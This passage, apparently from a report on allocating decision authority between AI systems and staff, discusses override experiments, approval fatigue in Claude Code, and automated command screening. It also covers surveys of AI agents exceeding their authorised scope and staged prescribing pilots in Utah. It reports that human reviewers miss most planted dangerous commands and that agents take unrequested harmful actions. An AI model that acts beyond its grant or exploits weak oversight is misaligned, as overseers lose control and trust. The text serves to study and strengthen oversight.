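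To decide who should read an X-ray, the radiology researchers compared the radiologist alone, the AI alone and the radiologist with the AI. For each AI prediction, they chose the arrangement with the lowest value of

*m × V + C*,

where *V* is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses, *m* is the cost of one missed diagnosis in dollars, and *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time. Most cases went to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to the two together. The AI in this experiment dates from 2019. A newer one would make fewer errors, but radiologists could still count its evidence twice.

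Amateurs seem to make different mistakes from professionals. In the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave the AI's evidence and their own, on a scale where 1 is correct if the two are independent. The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6, while the radiologists had given the AI's 0.26 and their own 0.87. Perhaps professionals know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs trust the advice but overrate themselves. If so, a firm should show experienced buyers the AI's track record and new shop staff their own.

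### Choosing which cases go to the AI, the person or both

The fact-checking experiment also provides the best recent evidence on people overruling a large language model. A firm can copy its method for questions with two possible answers, if someone can eventually establish which was right.

1. Adjust the AI's probabilities so that they are accurate on average. Of the statements it rates 70% likely to be true, 70% should be true.
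2. Show people these probabilities and let them decide. For each probability *x*, record the share of decisions they get right, *V(x)*.
3. Work out how often the AI would be right alone. If it always gives the likelier answer, that share is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*.
4. Let the AI decide wherever its share is higher than *V(x)*, and give people the remaining cases.

When GPT-4o put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, it could do no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance at 24%, answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time, compared with about 73% for people. If whoever is more accurate should decide, the AI should decide when its estimate is below 33% or above 69%.

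Agarwal and colleagues then tested the rule on new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

In the second row, people who could overrule the AI on every statement did a point worse than the AI alone. Participants in the first stage had matched the AI, at 73.5%, so the safest conclusion is that a general right to overrule did not improve results. Limiting people to the cases where the AI was unsure gained 1.6 points over the AI alone. Showing them the AI's estimate in those cases made almost no difference.

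When a new model arrives, the firm can easily reconsider the division by keeping its record of *V(x)* and putting in the new model's probabilities. With GPT-4o, people would keep 45.5% of the statements, more than three times their share with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even their share with GPT-5.6 Sol may be too high, because the statements that are still difficult for a much stronger model may be harder for people too.

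The researchers checked 20 cases in which the newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Some of the model's recorded errors were therefore not errors. A firm that scores its AI against past staff decisions can likewise count correct answers as errors, and so credit people with overrides that did harm.

Sorting cases by the AI's confidence does not help when the AI lacks a relevant fact, such as Friday's road closure, and its confidence does not reflect the gap. The retailer therefore also needs a way for managers to intervene in stock orders without being asked.

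### How a firm can measure its own overrides

The retailer's software should record what the AI chose, what the person would have chosen and what the firm finally did. The person should choose before seeing the AI's answer, as the Boston inspectors did, because a recommendation can change the choice. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly by changing the consequences a judge could face for a decision. Asking for a first choice every time takes work, so the firm could do it for a random tenth of decisions.

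For some decisions, the firm can compare the results of the manager's choice and the AI's afterwards. Suppose the AI recommended ordering 40 crates of milk, the manager ordered 60 instead, and customers bought 52. If each unsold crate costs $4 and each missing crate loses $6 of profit, the manager's order cost $32 and the AI's would have cost $72, so the override saved $40. But if the firm had ordered 40 crates, the milk would have sold out and the sales records would not have shown how much more customers wanted. The firm could not then have calculated what the manager's order would have cost.

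Most decisions are like that second case, because the firm sees only the result of the option it chose. Researchers have found partial ways around this, such as tracking applicants whom the firm passed over at first but hired later, or having a panel of specialists judge the case. But applicants who are still available months later may differ from the rest, and a panel can share the prejudices of the person it is checking.

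The most reliable way to decide whether people should be able to overrule the AI is to have software pick at random whose choice takes effect each time the two disagree. The firm then compares the results of the cases decided by the person with those decided by the AI. It doesn't need to randomize when they agree, since the outcome would be the same either way.

A manager who knows that half of all overrides won't take effect may put less thought into them, or ask for 80 crates in the hope of getting 60. The retailer could instead give 100 randomly chosen shops the right to override, withhold it from the other 100 and compare their profits. Drawing lots case by case shows whether the overrides themselves are good. Comparing shops also captures the right's effect on managers' effort and willingness to stay, but the result is less precise because shops differ.

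#### An example with shop managers

Suppose the retailer tries this when it hires shop managers. For each vacancy, a regional manager interviews the finalists, rules out anyone unsuitable and names a favourite. The AI's ranking is shown only after that. If the AI's top choice differs from the manager's, the retailer picks between the two applicants at random. In the EU, the retailer should take legal advice first, because the AI's ranking will sometimes determine who gets the job.

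A hire counts as a success if the new manager is still there after a year and the shop has met its sales target. The illustrative results below cover three years.

| Case | Hires | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional manager and AI agreed | 84 | 63 | 75% |
| They disagreed, and the manager's choice got the job | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| They disagreed, and the AI's choice got the job | 18 | 12 | 67% |

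The fair comparison is between the last two rows, which differ by a single success. Without the draw, the retailer would have only something like the first two rows, and might conclude that overriding the AI lowers the success rate by 14 percentage points. But the AI's own choices also succeeded less than 75% of the time in cases of disagreement, presumably because those vacancies were harder to fill or had no outstanding applicant.

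Eighteen hires in each group are far too few to settle the matter. At the usual 95% confidence level, the AI's choices could be anywhere from 26 percentage points worse to 37 points better. To narrow the margin of error to 10 points either way, the retailer would need about 350 disagreements. At 12 a year, that would take nearly 30 years, and the retailer would have replaced the AI many times by then.

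The retailer could get an answer sooner by running the draw on a similar job that it fills more often. If it hired 600 assistant managers a year and the AI and the regional managers disagreed on 180 of them, it would have 350 disagreements in about two years. For each disagreement, it could also ask three regional managers from elsewhere to read both applicants' files, without telling them which applicant the AI preferred. Their verdicts would arrive within weeks and cover both applicants, but would show only which applicant other regional managers prefer, not which one would run the shop better.

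### Whom to let override, and when

The simplest rule is to let everyone override any of the AI's decisions. This rule did badly at the spare-parts retailer and in the bail courts. It suits a firm best when staff often know something important that the AI cannot learn, which might well be true for the first few months of a new AI with poor access to the shops' data.

Another rule is to give the right to override only to people who have used it well. Suppose each of the 200 shop managers overrides 50 stock orders a year. As with the judges, 90% of the managers do worse than the AI, losing $10 per override, and 10% do better, gaining $15. The retailer loses $75,000 a year if every manager may override, but gains $15,000 if only the better 10% may.

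These managers are hard to identify. If every manager had only a 50% chance of being right on each override, about 10 of the 200 would still get at least 20 out of 30 right. If the retailer gave those 10 the right to override, it would be rewarding luck. It should judge them again on their next 30 overrides, because only skill should carry over. The regional managers make too few hires for such a test, so the retailer cannot use this rule for hiring.

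A firm can also limit the number of overrides. Hoffman and colleagues cite later theoretical work by the economist Alexander Frankel, who found conditions under which a cap on exceptions is the firm's best policy. A manager with five overrides a month has a reason to save them for the orders they feel most strongly about. That helps if the strong feelings come from good information, but not if they come from favoritism, such as a recruiter's wish to hire friends.

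A company needs less information about individuals if it lists the kinds of case in which people may override the AI, and the spare-parts experiment suggests this can work. The retailer could let managers change orders for products it has sold for less than three months, and for any day with a local event that is missing from the AI's data. A company can also allow overrides in only one direction. For example, it might let a clerk pay a refund that the AI has refused, which risks about $30, but not refuse one that the AI has granted. The list needs regular revision, since a product that was new in spring has a sales history by autumn.

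For hiring shop managers, the best rule is probably to let regional managers overrule the AI if they give a written reason. They know things about a shop's staff that aren't in any record, the job is more complex than the ones Hoffman and colleagues studied, and writing 40 short explanations a year takes very little time. The reason should name a fact, such as "two of the shop's supervisors worked under this applicant and left". A reason like "not the right fit" could reflect knowledge, error or prejudice, and nobody could check which.

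However, this rule shuts out sound judgements based on tacit knowledge. The retailer could accept a few unexplained overrides from each manager and track how they turn out. It can also use the reasons managers give for changing stock orders to improve the AI's orders. If a third of those reasons mention roadworks, the retailer can give the AI the council's roadworks calendar, and managers will no longer need to correct those orders.

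## Checking who really decides once the AI is in place

By this stage the retailer has settled formal authority by writing down who may decide what and who may overrule the AI. A year later, under the same rules, the purchasing director may still sign every milk contract while the AI in effect picks the dairy. This can happen because the director has too much to read, the AI controls which options the director sees, or following the AI protects the director from blame.

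### More requests than people can read

Aghion and Tirole argued that overloaded bosses approve proposals they would otherwise refuse. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, used to ask the user's permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

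Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users see plans less often. The retailer could have a planner approve the AI's ordering rules for fresh food once a week, instead of 200 separate orders a day.

As people get used to the agent, many stop approving its actions one by one. Anthropic found in a February 2026 study, reproduced in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, that experienced users approve its actions automatically more often but also interrupt it more often. A summary on jc-aiwiki gives the figures. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more did so in over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted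 5% of the agent's turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users.

These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That may give them more real authority than clicking "yes" did, because someone who interrupts has usually noticed something. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. Part of the rise in interruptions may also come from the switch itself, since a user who approves each step can object at the next request without interrupting. People who disliked the agent also probably quit long before their 750th session.

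Anthropic also tested whether requiring human approval stops dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the command shown in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing harmful could run. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

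The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that interruptions are useless. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so combining their refusals with the check would have blocked just under 90%. In August 2026 Anthropic made this kind of screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. The check reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Willison (2026), in the comment *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve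 actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated screening contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

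Screening moves formal authority over most commands from the user to a check that Anthropic designed, though users can add rules or switch it off. The check is designed to catch dangerous commands, not poor judgement. At the retailer, a similar check might block an order for 8,000 crates of milk, but it would let through an order for 40 when 60 would be better.

People now supervise much larger pieces of work than single commands. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate doesn't show how much the supervisors changed the work. Supervisors have a good deal of real authority over such work if they reject two plans in five, but almost none if they approve nearly everything unread.

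### Control over the options people see

Having plenty of time does not help a purchasing director evaluate dairies that the AI left off its shortlist. If the AI picks three of 40 dairies by criteria unrelated to the director's, the one the director would have liked best has a 7.5% chance of being on the shortlist.

The firm may not fully control the AI's criteria either. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) describes three levels of control over a commercial AI. The vendor trains it towards certain values, the firm writes its instructions, and staff ask it questions. The firm and its staff can change what the AI recommends, but only within a range the vendor's training sets. Park calls this range the behavioural feasible set.

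Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the AI recommends B with probability *p* when the wording is neutral. New instructions can shift that probability, but only by a limited amount, *κ*. Park measures the shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For the AI to favour A, the probability of B has to fall below one half, which requires *κ* to be at least

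*½ × ln(1 / (4 × p × (1 − p)))*.

This is 0.51 when *p* is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. An AI that recommends the same dairy 999 times out of 1,000 therefore needs more than five times as much room to change its recommendation as one that recommends it 900 times.

Anyone can test whether a model's recommendation ever reverses, even though nobody outside the vendor can look up *κ*. Park ran 20 two-option business scenarios on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on Meta's Llama both before and after the training that gives it the vendor's values. After that training, Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it legitimate reason to. The commercial models were about as rigid or more so. In a separate ranking task, the training changed which of a firm's stakeholders Llama put first, so it did not make the model neutral.

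The Llama comparison is the stronger evidence because Park could test the same model before and after. The commercial models' rigidity might have other causes. Some rigidity is welcome, since the retailer would not want an AI that recommends selling spoiled food whenever sales are poor. The experiments measured what the models recommended, not what managers then did.

The retailer can run a small version of this test. It asks the AI 100 times to choose between a national and a regional dairy, then repeats the question, adding only that the board will pay 3% more for a shorter supply chain. If the AI still recommends the national dairy almost every time, the director will have to make the case for the regional one without the AI's help.

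### Cover for the person who signs

A manager may read everything, know of a better option and still follow the AI, because the manager faces milder consequences for a mistake when the AI recommended it. The clearest evidence comes from bail decisions in Kentucky.

Judges there already saw a computer's prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. From June 2011, when the predicted risk was low or moderate, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail, which is a sum the defendant has to post to leave jail. The predictions stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the information.

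Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common, an increase of 10 to 15 percentage points, in the cases the recommendation covered, relative to high-risk cases, which received no recommendation. If judges had used the tool only to learn about defendants, the recommendation should have changed nothing. This estimate comes from the March 2024 version of the paper, and the 30–40% mentioned earlier for marginal cases is another estimate of the same effect. Comparing cases just below and just above the risk cut-off, before and after the change, also showed a clear effect.

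Albright's explanation is that recommendations protect judges from some of the blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can share the blame with the legislature behind the recommendation only if the judge followed it. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because some judges may simply have wanted to do what the legislature asked.

The same reasoning applies to a regional manager at the retailer. Suppose the regional manager's favourite applicant has a 25% chance of failing as a shop manager and the AI's has a 40% chance. Suppose also that a failure damages the regional manager's career prospects by the equivalent of $10,000 after overruling the AI, but only $5,000 after following it. The expected loss is then $2,500 for the favourite and $2,000 for the AI's choice, so the regional manager will hire the worse applicant. With these figures for career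 damage, that remains true until the AI's applicant is twice as likely to fail as the favourite.

Cover from blame can also help a firm whose managers are too cautious, for example if they never hire anyone from outside retail because they fear being blamed. Whether it helps or harms the firm, this cover gives real authority to whoever decides when the AI labels a candidate "recommended". The retailer can reduce this effect by showing regional managers the scores without a recommendation.

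Some people follow recommendations more than others. In Kentucky, judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation, and this was the main reason Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same risk score. The average rate at which regional managers follow the AI could similarly hide that some always follow it and others ignore it.

### When the AI has a place on the organization chart

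Some firms now give an AI agent a name, a job title and a manager. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked whether managers check an AI "employee" less carefully than an AI tool. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources. Of these, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their firm lists AI agents on its organization or work charts.

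The managers then had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. Finance managers received budgets, and human resources managers received job descriptions. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same under all three labels. After exclusions, the analysis covered 813 people.

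Across all 813 managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The fall in errors caught appeared only among managers whose firms already list AI agents, and the table shows results for that group. The last column adds the label's estimated effect to the average in the middle column.

| Outcome | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
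| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors, fell by 16%. The human label caused no comparable fall, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the result.

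Asking for another reviewer was often sensible. Managers earned money for asking if they had caught less than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught more. In this group, the AI-employee label made their requests match their performance better. In a real firm, though, the second reviewer may assume that the first has already read the document carefully.

If 23% of the people in the analysis worked at firms that list AI agents, the result comes from roughly 190 managers, or about 60 per label. Firms also chose whether to list agents. Wiles and colleagues found that firm size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not account for the pattern, but another feature of these firms still might. The finding needs to be replicated with more managers from such firms.

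Summaries sometimes omit this limit. A summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) by BCG, the consulting firm whose researchers worked on the study, reports an 18% fall in errors identified but doesn't mention that it applies to a minority. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* covers the paper's July 2026 version, which again puts the fall at about 16% and limits it to firms that list agents.

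Wiles told HCAMag that every AI agent should have a human owner who answers for its mistakes, as One New Zealand requires. The experiment did not test whether this helps, but it seems likely to, since the managers who caught fewer errors also felt less responsible for them.

### Agents that act beyond their grant

In all of these cases the decision at least reaches a person. AI agents also sometimes do things nobody authorised, and several surveys suggest that most large users of agents have seen this happen.

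Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) is the source of one figure in circulation. According to Business Wire, 445 IT and security professionals took the online survey in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. An August 2026 report that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates prepared for Cequence Security gives a higher figure, 65% of enterprises, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports a similar result, about half of companies, from a third security company, Salt Security.

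All three companies benefit if firms worry about this. The surveys also count firms, so we can learn little from them about how often an agent oversteps. If a firm's agents took a million actions a year, and each action had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the agent's authority, the firm would still have a 63% chance of at least one such action that year.

An agent can also go beyond what the firm intended while staying within what the software allows. The retailer should compare the AI's action log with its written list of decision rights every month. The log might show that the AI has been agreeing new delivery dates with suppliers, a right that is not on the list. If nobody objects, the AI will acquire that right by habit, as employees often do.

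### Testing who has real authority

Planting errors is the most direct way to test a reviewer. Software inserts a few wrong proposals among the real ones, records whether the reviewer catches them, and blocks them even if the reviewer approves them. The errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, and some should come late in a shift. They should be rare, because reviewers who keep finding them will become more alert than usual. Staff should know that the firm plants errors, but not when. If reviewers catch 10 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to show that they are not catching 70%.

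Time per approval is easy to measure. If reading a receipt and checking it against the returns policy takes 40 seconds and the typical approval takes six, the reviewer isn't reading. A long time proves less, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. Comparing cases helps, because someone who is really deciding should take longer over a return without a receipt than over an ordinary one.

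Reviewers with the same override rate can differ widely in how many of the AI's errors they catch. Suppose the AI is wrong about 20 refunds in 1,000. One reviewer rejects 30 refunds, including 14 of the 20 errors. Another rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, fewer than one error. Both have an override rate of 3%, the same rate at which Claude Code's users refused permission. A rate of zero is more informative, because a reviewer who approved all 1,000 refunds must have let all 20 errors through.

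None of these measures shows who controls the options, because a director can study three dairies thoroughly without knowing which others the AI left out. For a sample of contracts, someone should ask the director soon after signing which alternative came second and what would have made it the better choice. A director who has to reopen the AI's summary to answer probably relied on the AI's comparison. The retailer can also have a buyer assess five of the 37 rejected dairies, picked at random. If the buyer would have shortlisted one of them, the AI may have dropped about seven good dairies, though a sample of five gives only a rough estimate.

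To test for cover, the retailer could repeat the Kentucky comparison on purpose. It would show regional managers the score of every applicant for assistant manager, and add the word "recommended" for a random half of those above a certain score. If the managers interview more of that half than of the other, the word itself is influencing them, because it adds no information about the applicant beyond the score.

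### What weak checking does to the value of a review

The earlier threshold of $107 for reviewing a refund assumed that reviewers catch 70% of the AI's errors. If planted errors show that they catch only 10%, the threshold rises to

*$1.50 / (0.02 × 0.10) = $750*.

The table repeats the calculation for other catch rates. Reviewing documents and approving commands differ from checking refunds, so the measured rates only indicate what is possible.

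| Share of errors caught | Where the share comes from | An error must cost more than | Average saving on a $30 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Original assumption | $107 | 42 cents |
| 41% | All managers told "AI tool" by Wiles and colleagues | $183 | 25 cents |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers | $551 | 8 cents |
| 10% | Illustrative result of planted errors | $750 | 6 cents |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | $1,500 | 3 cents |

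Reviewing only the flagged tenth of refunds had been the cheapest arrangement, at 55 cents per refund, but it pays for itself only if reviewers catch at least 42% of the errors. If they catch only 10%, it costs 76 cents per refund, compared with 65 cents for no review, so the retailer would lose about $456 a day on reviewers who change almost nothing.

The daily sample of 100 refunds would also stop working as a warning that the AI had become less accurate. If its error rate jumped from 2% to 7%, reviewers who catch 10% of errors would find about five a week instead of one or two, and a busy supervisor could easily put the increase down to chance.

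Even for supplier contracts, a $120 review that catches 10% of errors prevents an average loss of only $100, so it would have to catch 12% to break even. But the retailer should try to improve the review before abandoning it, for example by giving the director the list of rejected dairies and an hour without other work. If the review caught 70% of errors, it could cost almost six times as much and still be worthwhile.

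## Widening and withdrawing the AI's authority over time

The retailer will learn more about its AI with every month of use, and may change the model, its instructions or its tasks, so an allocation that was right at first can be wrong within months. Authority can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it, as it did when Claude Code's users began to approve its actions automatically. The retailer therefore needs rules for when to give the AI more authority and when to take some back.

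### Authority as a loan

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that formal authority stays with the boss, who can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The boss can only lend authority by promising not to overrule, and no contract makes that promise binding. On this view, a retailer that lets its AI place every stock order on its own has only lent it that right and can take it back.

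The promise holds only while keeping it is worth more to the boss than breaking it. Let *G* be the one-off gain from overruling a decision. Let *V₁* be the yearly profit while the subordinate believes the promise, *V₀* the yearly profit once they stop believing it, and *r* the yearly rate at which the boss discounts the future. In its simplest form, the condition for keeping the promise is

*G ≤ (V₁ − V₀) / r*.

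Suppose a buyer who trusts the purchasing director searches harder for good suppliers, which earns the retailer $20,000 a year more than if the buyer expected to be overruled. At a discount rate of 10%, that trust is worth $200,000. If the buyer picks a dairy that costs $50,000 more than another, the director should let the choice stand. But if the retailer will probably automate the buyer's job soon, the discount rate should be higher. At 50%, the trust is worth only $40,000, and the director will overrule the buyer.

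Baker and colleagues also show that the boss's temptation to break the promise depends on what the boss knows. A director who never learns of the cheaper dairy has no reason to overrule the buyer. An AI that compares each buyer's choice with every other offer could therefore make it harder for the director to leave buyers alone, even if the AI has no authority.

If an AI works equally well whether or not anyone overrules it, *V₁* and *V₀* are equal. The retailer loses nothing in future by overruling it, so the retailer doesn't need to promise anything. It can give the AI authority for a single day, which would be a poor way to motivate a human buyer.

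The condition still applies to people who deal with the AI. Suppose dairies learn that the director often cancels what the AI has agreed, and start to hold back their best offers. If this costs $3,000 on each of 120 contracts a year, the retailer loses $360,000 a year, which has a present value of $3.6 million at a discount rate of 10%. The retailer would then do better to limit what the AI may agree to than to keep reversing its agreements.

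### A Bayesian rule for adjusting authority

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* proposes a way to set an AI's authority continuously. The firm needs a second source of recommendations that it has already validated, such as the formula a retailer used for stock orders before it had an AI. The final order is a weighted average:

*order = α × AI's order + (1 − α) × formula's order*.

The weight *α* measures the AI's authority. At 0 the firm ignores the AI, and at 1 it follows the AI completely.

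Before choosing the weight, the firm uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the conditions it faces. Suppose the retailer starts the day with a 10% chance that milk demand is about to be disrupted, and the AI, after reading the news, puts the chance at 70%. The updated chance is

*(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21*.

The firm then calculates Belief-at-Risk by multiplying the belief's uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the expected loss, and increasing the result if the belief has just changed sharply. If a disruption would cost $1,000, Belief-at-Risk rises here from $47 to $158. The rule subtracts this amount from the value of following the AI, in proportion to the AI's weight. It also subtracts penalties for risk, for departing from the validated formula and for the cost of intervening.

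In a simplified one-day version, suppose following the AI fully would gain $200, and the penalty for departing from the formula rises with the square of the weight given to the AI, up to $100. The best weight is then (200 − Belief-at-Risk) / 200, which falls from 0.77 to 0.21. If the formula recommends 40 crates and the AI recommends 60, the retailer's order falls from 55 crates to 44.

The firm thus narrows the AI's authority when its own beliefs become uncertain, unstable or more worrying, and widens it when the AI's evidence improves. A change in the AI's stated confidence has no effect by itself, which is sensible because an AI can be confident and wrong.

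Belief-at-Risk falls when the firm is nearly certain, even if it is nearly certain of a disruption. It is $500 when a disruption is 50% likely but only about $80 when one is 99% likely. This is reasonable if the AI handles disruptions well but dangerous if it fails during them, in which case the firm should use one of the other risk measures the paper allows. The weighted average also works only for quantities. Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a refund, can't be averaged, so the firm has to adjust a limit or the share of cases that go to the AI instead.

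#### What was simulated and what was observed

The paper tests the rule on investment decisions, first in simulated markets with simulated AI. When the AI was fragile, following it completely lost 2.5% a year on average, while following the rule earned 5.6%. When the AI was reliably good, the rule earned 6.1%, compared with 8.9% for following the AI completely. The rule therefore protected against a fragile AI but gave up 2.8 percentage points of annual return when the AI was good.

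It also scored higher than five simpler rules in three of four simulated settings. The score measured governance quality in much the same way as the measure the rule is designed to maximize, so the result is weak evidence that the rule would help a firm. A simpler rule that moved quickly back towards the validated process did slightly better where the AI was persistently poor.

The second test replayed real market data with stored AI output, which the researcher altered to make it better or worse. The table gives the average weight on the AI and the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its variability.

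| AI output | Weight on the AI | Sharpe ratio, rule | Sharpe ratio, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reliability | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Improving | 0.37 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Noisy | 0.41 | 0.53 | 1.22 |
| High reliability | 0.54 | 0.39 | 1.56 |

The weight moved in the intended direction, but the investment results got worse as the AI got better. Results from one stretch of market history can easily be misleading, and the paper does not present the rule as a trading strategy. But nobody has observed a firm using the rule with a live AI, so the evidence shows only that the rule adjusts authority as designed, not that it would improve firms' decisions.

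### What a clean record can establish

A simpler approach is to widen the AI's authority after enough decisions without an error. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* independent decisions without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*.

For 300 decisions this is 0.99%, close to the 3/*n* rule used earlier for the objective gap. An AI that errs 1% of the time would produce a clean run of 300 about once in twenty attempts. If the retailer tried ten such products, there would be a 40% chance that at least one had a clean record, and the retailer would probably buy that one.

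The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed any error. If reviewers catch only a share *q* of errors, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*n* × *q*). With a catch rate of 10%, 300 decisions without a detected error are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 10%.

Even a true error rate well below 1% can be too high if each error is expensive. Suppose the AI saves $2.86 on each stock order (the earlier $20 a week divided by seven) but occasionally reorders a recalled food, which costs $50,000. That error cancels the savings if it happens once in 17,500 orders. An AI that made the error twice as often would lose the retailer money, but would still have a 97% chance of completing 300 orders without making it.

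The table shows how many clean decisions the retailer would need to be 95% confident that the rare loss does not cancel the savings. All figures are illustrative.

| Decision | Saving from using the AI | Rare loss | Break-even rate | Clean decisions needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $1.75 | $100,000, organised fraud | 1 in 57,000 | 171,000 | 43 days |
| Stock order | $2.86 | $50,000, recalled food | 1 in 17,500 | 52,500 | 9 months |
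| Supplier contract | $2,000 | $1 million, failed supplier | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 12.5 years |
| Hiring | $500 | $1 million, discrimination case | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 150 years |

The retailer could plausibly give the AI authority over refunds based on its record. For contracts and hiring, the retailer would have changed models many times before it had enough decisions to judge the AI by.

These times are also too short if errors occur together. All 200 shops use the same AI and face the same weather, so 200 orders on one day are not 200 independent tests. If errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, then by a standard correction each order provides about a twenty-first as much evidence as an independent one, so the nine months for stock orders become 15 years. A year without a product recall also doesn't test how the AI handles recalls.

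The retailer can usually do more by limiting the loss from an error than by waiting. If ordinary software blocks recalled products and the worst remaining error costs $500, the break-even error rate is one in 175 orders. Assuming again that errors are independent, 525 orders without an error are enough, and the retailer places that many in three days.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a trial that gives Nolla Health's AI authority to prescribe acne treatments in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

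The AI in Utah's pilot can prescribe only topical treatments, only to adults, and not for severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It has to choose from preapproved treatment pathways, using facial images and structured clinical data. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

Whether 100 or 500 patients are enough depends on how rare the important errors are. The table shows the chance of at least one error in each group.

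| True error rate | Among the first 100 patients | Among the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The stages should therefore reveal a common fault, such as a habit of choosing too strong a cream. They will probably miss an error that affects one patient in 1,000, and a weekly sample of ten prescriptions would include such an error only about once every two years.

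These figures assume that the physician recognises every error. A photograph that misled the AI might also mislead a physician who sees only the images and answers the AI used. A bad reaction may also appear only after the patient has used the cream for some time, so following up with patients could reveal more than reviewing prescriptions again.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. That leaves up to four disagreements per 100 patients, but the percentage doesn't show whether they were matters of taste or dangerous mistakes. If the disagreement rate doubled from 4% to 8%, an alarm triggered by eight disagreements in 100 patients would miss the change almost half the time.

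The limits on what the AI may prescribe probably protect patients more than the patient numbers do. A wrong acne cream can do harm, but much less than a wrong heart drug. If the AI could prescribe any medicine, the stages would be far too short.

Another Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, gives the AI authority over one drug class at a time. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class before the AI can renew those drugs on its own, and that physicians then review a random sample of about 10%. Even if all 250 are correct, the true error rate could still be 1.2%, but at least success in one class doesn't give the AI authority over another. The retailer could likewise make its AI qualify separately for packaged food, fresh food and alcohol.

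### Why a record may not carry over

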